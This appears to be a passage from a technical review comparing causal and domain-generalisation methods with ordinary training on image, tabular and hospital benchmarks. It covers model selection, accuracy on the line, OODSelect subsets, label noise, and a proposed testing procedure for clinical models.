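Researchers who propose a causal method usually test it themselves, often on data they built to contain the problem it solves. In broader comparisons, where many methods are tested on the same data with similar tuning, ordinary training usually does about as well as any of them. This may be because the causal assumptions rarely hold in practice, or because the benchmarks seldom contain the kind of change that causal methods guard against.

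### Image benchmarks

DomainBed, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released in 2020, is the best-known comparison for images. It tests domain generalisation, training on several environments ("domains") and predicting in one the model has never seen. In its PACS dataset, for example, the environments are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) describes DomainBed as covering 15 methods and seven datasets. No method consistently did significantly better than ordinary training.

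The results of these comparisons depend heavily on how researchers choose the final model. Every method has settings, such as the strength of IRM's penalty, and each combination of settings gives a different model. On the coloured digits, where the link between colour and label reverses between training and test, researchers had been using the test environment to choose among these models. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that most of the gains on that dataset vanished when they chose models without using the test environment. Choosing by accuracy in the training environments has the opposite bias, because it favours the models that rely most on colour.

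Zhang and colleagues also cite WILDS, a benchmark with seven datasets that include satellite images, tissue slides and text. Koh and colleagues, who created it, used it to test IRM and CORAL. CORAL matches the mean and covariance of the features across environments. Neither method did better than ordinary training on any dataset, and both were more than 10 percentage points less accurate than ordinary training at identifying tumours.

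### Sixteen tabular tasks

Tables with named columns allow a more direct test of whether causes predict better than other inputs. Image benchmarks can't test this directly, because pixels are neither causes nor effects of the target in any useful sense. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, used 16 tabular tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They consulted published research and a medical practitioner to sort each task's inputs.

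- Causal inputs almost certainly affect the target, and it is hard to argue that the target affects them.
- Arguably causal inputs include all of these, along with inputs that may also be affected by the target and inputs that plausibly, but not certainly, affect it.
- Anti-causal inputs are almost certainly effects of the target, and it is hard to argue that they affect it.

In the diabetes task, sex, education, marital status and past smoking count as causal. Obesity is only arguably causal, because it raises the risk of diabetes but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. High blood pressure and heart disease are anti-causal. The environments are racial groups.

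For each set of inputs, Nastl and Hardt trained models using boosted trees, several kinds of neural networks, and methods designed for robustness. They tuned each method for 50 rounds, using only validation data from the training domains. In the eight tasks with enough training domains, they also ran five causal methods, including IRM and REx. The main results come from about 42,000 models.

In all 16 tasks, models that used every input had the highest accuracy, or were within the margin of error of it, in both the training domains and the new one. They also lost less accuracy in the new domain, and their drop was significantly smaller than that of the causal models in seven tasks. The causal models had a significantly smaller drop only in the hospital mortality task, because they predicted the more common outcome for everyone.

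The strictly causal sets often contained too little information to be useful. In seven of the 16 tasks, models that used them effectively just predicted the more common outcome. The arguably causal sets make a fairer comparison. In 15 tasks, models that used them had a drop in accuracy indistinguishable from that of models that used the full set, but they still had no advantage in the new domain.

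The size of the differences varied greatly between tasks. The published graphs for two of them show roughly the following:

| Task | All inputs | Arguably causal | Causal | Range of accuracies in the new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 | about 60% to 80% |
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | about 82% to 84% |

In the diabetes task, even a constant prediction falls within this narrow range because most people don't have diabetes, so the choice of inputs could not have made much difference to accuracy. Nastl and Hardt report that their findings also hold for balanced accuracy, which gives both outcomes equal weight.

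More surprisingly, adding anti-causal inputs to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks that had anti-causal inputs. In those tasks, models using anti-causal inputs alone did no better than a constant prediction in the training domains, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. Adding these inputs could help if the mechanisms that produce them from the target had changed little, and the stable blanket keeps effects of the target under the same condition.

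The causal methods did no better than standard models trained on the arguably causal inputs. Invariant causal prediction returned causes in only one of six tasks. Another algorithm for finding causes included the number of weeks someone had worked among the causes of unemployment, although it is more likely a result.

Since some inputs are probably in the wrong group, Nastl and Hardt repeated the comparison after moving one input at a time. They also tried 500 random subsets of the inputs in each task. The full set remained best except when predicting whether pupils answer a question correctly. Removing the skill that the question tests improved accuracy in that task, but this skill is almost certainly a cause of the answer, so the exception doesn't favour causal predictors.

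Nastl and Hardt say their findings don't contradict the theory, because they think real tabular data are unlikely to meet the assumptions behind the worst-case result for causal parents. Hidden confounding, discussed in the previous section, is one likely reason. Each task also has only one test domain or group of domains, so the comparison measures accuracy under one shift rather than the worst accuracy across many shifts.

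Another explanation they suggest is that the domains may be reweighted versions of one another. If the weights depend only on the inputs, this is covariate shift, and the best classifier in one domain is also the best in the others. A flexible model trained on all the inputs can come close to that classifier. The argument doesn't extend to label shift, where the weights depend on the target.

Nastl and Hardt also point to two tasks where causal methods may help. One is predicting which pneumonia patients would die if not admitted to hospital, as in the asthma case. The other is predicting deaths in hospital after a change in the clinical records system. In both tasks, a developer can say in advance which mechanism will change.

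### Hospital data with added shifts

Zhang and colleagues tested eight methods, including ordinary training, on two tasks using hospital data. The first was to predict deaths among 30,680 intensive-care patients in different regions of the United States. The second was to make diagnoses from chest X-rays, with three American datasets for training and validation and a Spanish one for testing.

On the unaltered intensive-care data, ordinary training achieved an AUC of 0.879 in the new region, compared with 0.852 for a model trained on that region's own data. The region apparently differed little from the others, so a better method had no loss to prevent. Strong invariance penalties made predictions worse.

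The X-ray models did lose accuracy. For pneumonia, a model trained the ordinary way had an AUC of 0.718 on the Spanish images, compared with 0.841 for a model trained on other images from the same source. A model trained with CORAL reached 0.756, but no method was consistently better than ordinary training across the X-ray tasks.

The researchers then added a misleading variable to the intensive-care data. It matched the outcome in most training cases but in only 10% of test cases, and they varied how often it matched in training. They chose the final models once with held-out patients from the training regions and once with a separate validation environment, in which the variable matched the outcome half the time. The AUCs in the test region were as follows.

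| Matches in training | Model chosen on | Ordinary | IRM | REx | Best of the seven alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100% | Training regions | 0.305 | 0.347 | 0.349 | 0.400 |
| 80–100% | Validation environment | 0.678 | 0.733 | 0.612 | 0.733 |
| 60–80% | Training regions | 0.694 | 0.704 | 0.702 | 0.726 |
| 60–80% | Validation environment | 0.697 | 0.748 | 0.716 | 0.757 |
| 40–60% | Training regions | 0.865 | 0.862 | 0.871 | 0.872 |
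| 40–60% | Validation environment | 0.865 | 0.868 | 0.845 | 0.868 |

The alternatives gained most when the misleading variable predicted the outcome almost perfectly in training. In that case ordinary training did worse than chance, but so did every alternative when the researchers chose models on the training regions. Choosing models on the validation environment instead raised the score of ordinary training by 0.373, far more than any change of method did. The last column slightly overstates the performance of the alternatives because it shows the best of seven, chosen after the test.

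A model trained without the added variable scored about 0.87, so it is better to leave out a variable known to be unreliable. Another experiment supports this. The researchers removed patients so that men died much more often than women in the training regions and much less often in the test region. With models chosen on the training regions, ordinary training scored 0.652 with the patient's sex as an input and 0.766 without it. The best alternative scored 0.657 with it and 0.782 without it. In the corresponding X-ray experiment, including the patient's sex made no clear difference.

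Zhang and colleagues note that these added correlations are simple and extreme, while real ones are subtler and harder to isolate. If a model will stay in large American hospitals, they say ordinary training may be enough, even if the model relies on correlations peculiar to those hospitals. If it may be used anywhere in the world, they recommend making the training environments as diverse as possible. A hospital with enough labelled data can train its own model instead. In almost all their tests, this worked better than transferring one from elsewhere.

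### When a benchmark can show a difference

Suppose someone plots many models on a graph, with accuracy in the training conditions on one axis and accuracy in a new environment on the other. On many benchmarks the points lie close to a rising line. Miller and colleagues documented this pattern, called accuracy on the line, in 2021. Formally, there is a slope a and a small tolerance ε such that every model f satisfies

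|Φ⁻¹(training-condition accuracy of f) − a · Φ⁻¹(new-environment accuracy of f)| ≤ ε

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%.

If models' accuracy in training conditions correlates positively with their accuracy elsewhere, the best model in training conditions should also be the best elsewhere. Relying on spurious correlations raises accuracy in training conditions and lowers it elsewhere, so many researchers took this positive relationship to mean that harmful spurious correlations are rare. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets*, showed that the relationship can also be negative and that researchers can overlook this. They warn against choosing models only by their accuracy in training conditions, a practice many benchmarks recommend.

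Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the benchmarks are at fault. They call a benchmark misspecified if its shift doesn't harm models that use spurious correlations. In an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, three of them state that a valid test requires the spurious correlation either to reverse in the new environment or to become much weaker relative to the noise.

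A small example shows how accuracy changes when a feature's relationship to the label weakens at deployment. Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability. Feature A has mean y in every environment, while feature B has mean y in training and m·y at deployment. Both have independent normal noise with variance 1. Ordinary training gives the two features equal weight, so the resulting model's accuracy at deployment is Φ((1 + m)/√2). A model that uses only A has accuracy Φ(1) for any m.

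| m at deployment | A and B | A alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 92% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 84% |
| 0 | 76% | 84% |
| −1 (full reversal) | 50% | 84% |

The two models are equally accurate when m is about 0.41, so B can lose more than half its strength before ordinary training becomes less accurate than using A alone. If B keeps its average but becomes noisier, its variance has to rise above 3 before A alone does better. On a benchmark with a milder shift than these, a method that correctly removed B would score worse than ordinary training.

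The coloured digits meet the condition, because the link between colour and label reverses in the test environment. Most of the leading benchmarks that Salaudeen and colleagues examined show accuracy on the line, which suggests they don't meet it. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), the benchmarks that show it include many of the image datasets in DomainBed and WILDS. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, and using them to build better tests.

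Stanford HAI also describes a set of X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition. A model can learn to look for the tube, and will then miss untreated patients. Testing the model at a second hospital wouldn't reveal the problem if that hospital also takes most of its X-rays after treatment.

None of this shows that developers generally need causal methods. A benchmark may show accuracy on the line because the differences between its hospitals are harmless, in which case ordinary training is the right choice for similar hospitals. If researchers kept only the datasets without this pattern, they would bias the comparison against ordinary training. But a benchmark without a harmful shift can't show whether a method would protect against one.

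### Subsets where better models do worse

A harmful shift may also affect only some of the test cases. Suppose one model is 90% accurate in training conditions and another is 80% accurate. On 60% of the cases from a new hospital, they score 95% and 75%. On the other 40%, they score 60% and 70%. The first model still has the higher overall accuracy, 81% to 73%, so the average doesn't reveal that it does worse on the second group.

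Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed OODSelect, a four-step method for finding such cases, in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*.

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the training environments and measure their accuracy there.
2. Record which cases from the new environment each model gets right.
3. Choose a subset size S and look for the S cases on which accuracy has the lowest correlation with accuracy in training conditions.
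4. Check the correlation on models that played no part in the choice.

Trying every subset in step 3 is impossible, so the method gives each case j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually to minimise

correlation + λ · (S − Σⱼ sⱼ)²

The second term keeps the total weight close to the chosen size. The largest subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower were as follows.

| Benchmark | Test cases | Subset | Share |
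|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments (CivilComments) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Objects from four photo collections (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife cameras (Terra Incognita) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Objects in four styles (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

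For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 on the full test set and −0.60 on the subset. For PACS, the correlation was 0.81 on the full test set, and there was little sign of a similar reversal.

Salaudeen and colleagues selected these cases because they had a negative correlation, and with thousands to choose from, some would fit that pattern by chance. They give several reasons to think chance isn't the whole explanation. The negative correlation persisted in models that weren't used for the selection, including models with a different architecture, though it was weaker. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and selected subsets of different sizes overlapped more than chance would predict. The cases that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the method wasn't just selecting difficult cases.

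These checks make it unlikely that the subsets are a quirk of particular models. But the researchers held out models and reused the same test cases, so the checks don't show that anyone could recognise such cases among new patients. A language model gave inconsistent descriptions of the image subsets. The X-ray data included clinical information, and one group of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs was somewhat more common in the selected subset (68% against 61%).

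Labelling mistakes could also produce the pattern. If a healthy patient's X-ray is labelled "finding", more accurate models are more likely to disagree with the label and be marked wrong. Random mistakes could hardly account for 77% of the X-rays, but two hospitals might apply a label differently to many patients.

A correlation also doesn't measure how much accuracy changes. If accuracy rises on the full set of X-rays while falling on 77% of them, it must rise more than three times as steeply on the other 23% as it falls on the 77%. The fall may therefore be small. A developer needs to know both the direction of the trend and how many more errors the model with higher overall accuracy makes on the 77%.

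MIT IMES's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* suggests that hospitals could use such subsets to improve their models. A hospital would need to test the revised model on new patients to know whether it had improved.

### Noisy labels

Incorrect labels in the training data can also reverse the usual relation between accuracy in training conditions and accuracy on shifted data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained neural networks on coloured digits until they fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. With no label noise or a rate of 15%, networks that were more accurate in training conditions were also more accurate on the shifted data. At 20% and 25%, higher accuracy in training conditions went with lower accuracy on the shifted data.

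A network can't learn a wrong label from the shape of the digit, so it has to memorise some irrelevant detail of that image. If many such details change at deployment, their effects on the prediction can add up. Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers. Suppose a model gives weight 1 to each of k irrelevant features, and deployment shifts each feature by an average of 0.5 against the correct answer, with independent noise of variance 1. If no correct prediction had a score above 5 before the shift, their theorem implies that at least

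1 − exp(−k(0.5 − 5/k)²/2)

of these predictions become wrong, provided k is at least 10. For 20 features, that is 46%. For 100, it is nearly all of them.

When a fixed share of labels is wrong, more training data can make a model less accurate when conditions change, because it has more wrong labels to memorise. In a simulation with noisy labels, a larger training set raised accuracy under the training conditions but lowered it under the shifted conditions.

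The researchers also trained more than 400 models on satellite images to which they had added a spurious link between region and label. With label noise, the correlation between the two accuracies was negative for models that fitted every training label but stayed positive for models that didn't, for example because training stopped early. Stopping early is an ordinary precaution that requires no causal knowledge, so a fair comparison should allow it for every method.

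### Large pretrained models

Most of these comparisons use models trained or adapted for one task. Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which learn from large collections of images and text and can classify new images without further training, on their selected subsets. The negative correlations disappeared, and the correlations on subsets from five benchmarks ranged from 0.62 for VLCS to 1.00 for the tumour slides.

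The researchers caution that this doesn't show the models are robust. A vision-language model hasn't trained specifically on the benchmark's training environments, so the training and test images may be equally unfamiliar to it. Or it may have seen both, since many of these datasets are public. A cleaner test would use images collected after the model's training ended.

Starting from a pretrained model doesn't remove the problem either. In the 2026 light-tunnel test by Kostin and colleagues, models trained on CLIP features from all three environments still had high error under the new intervention.

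### A test procedure

Developers can use these results to design a test of whether a causal method is worth using, for example in detecting a collapsed lung.

1. Name the mechanism that may change. Here it is the timing of X-rays, which determines whether patients already have a chest tube.
2. Find or build data in which that mechanism changes by known amounts. A hospital that began taking X-rays earlier would provide a natural test. Otherwise, the developer can label the tubes and resample the images, keeping the rate of collapsed lungs fixed while varying how often those patients have a tube. Resampling may also change how severe the cases are, because patients with tubes may be sicker, so the developer should compare severity between the test sets.
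3. Include a reversal, in which tubes are commoner among patients without a collapsed lung, as well as a test with no change and several in between. Keep the reversal out of the training data. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) shows why, using coloured digits. Standard methods did badly when colour reversed only in the test environment. When the training data also included a reversed environment, their worst accuracy was much closer to their typical accuracy.
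4. Choose settings without looking at the test data. A validation environment with an intermediate shift is better than the training environments alone, but every method must have access to it.
5. Compare the method with ordinary training on all inputs, giving both the same amount of tuning. The developer should also try ordinary training with the tubes masked out, and on data resampled so that tubes and collapsed lungs are unrelated. In the tests by Tan and colleagues on text from different sources, this sort of resampling did better than the more complicated methods.
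6. Report the error for each size of shift and for each combination of tube and diagnosis. The patients who matter most here are those with a collapsed lung and no tube, and an average can hide them. Name these groups before the test. If a search like OODSelect suggests others, check them on new cases.

If the causal method fails, the developer also needs to know why. The usual benchmarks don't show what contributed to poor performance, so *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2022) proposes splitting a method's error into components.

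Reporting results by size of shift also helps the developer choose between methods. In the example with features A and B, ordinary training is 8 percentage points more accurate when nothing changes and 34 points less accurate after a full reversal. If those were the only two possibilities, ordinary training would be more accurate on average unless more than about 19% of deployments involved a reversal. A developer who can't tolerate a model that does no better than chance might still prefer using A alone, even if reversals were much rarer.
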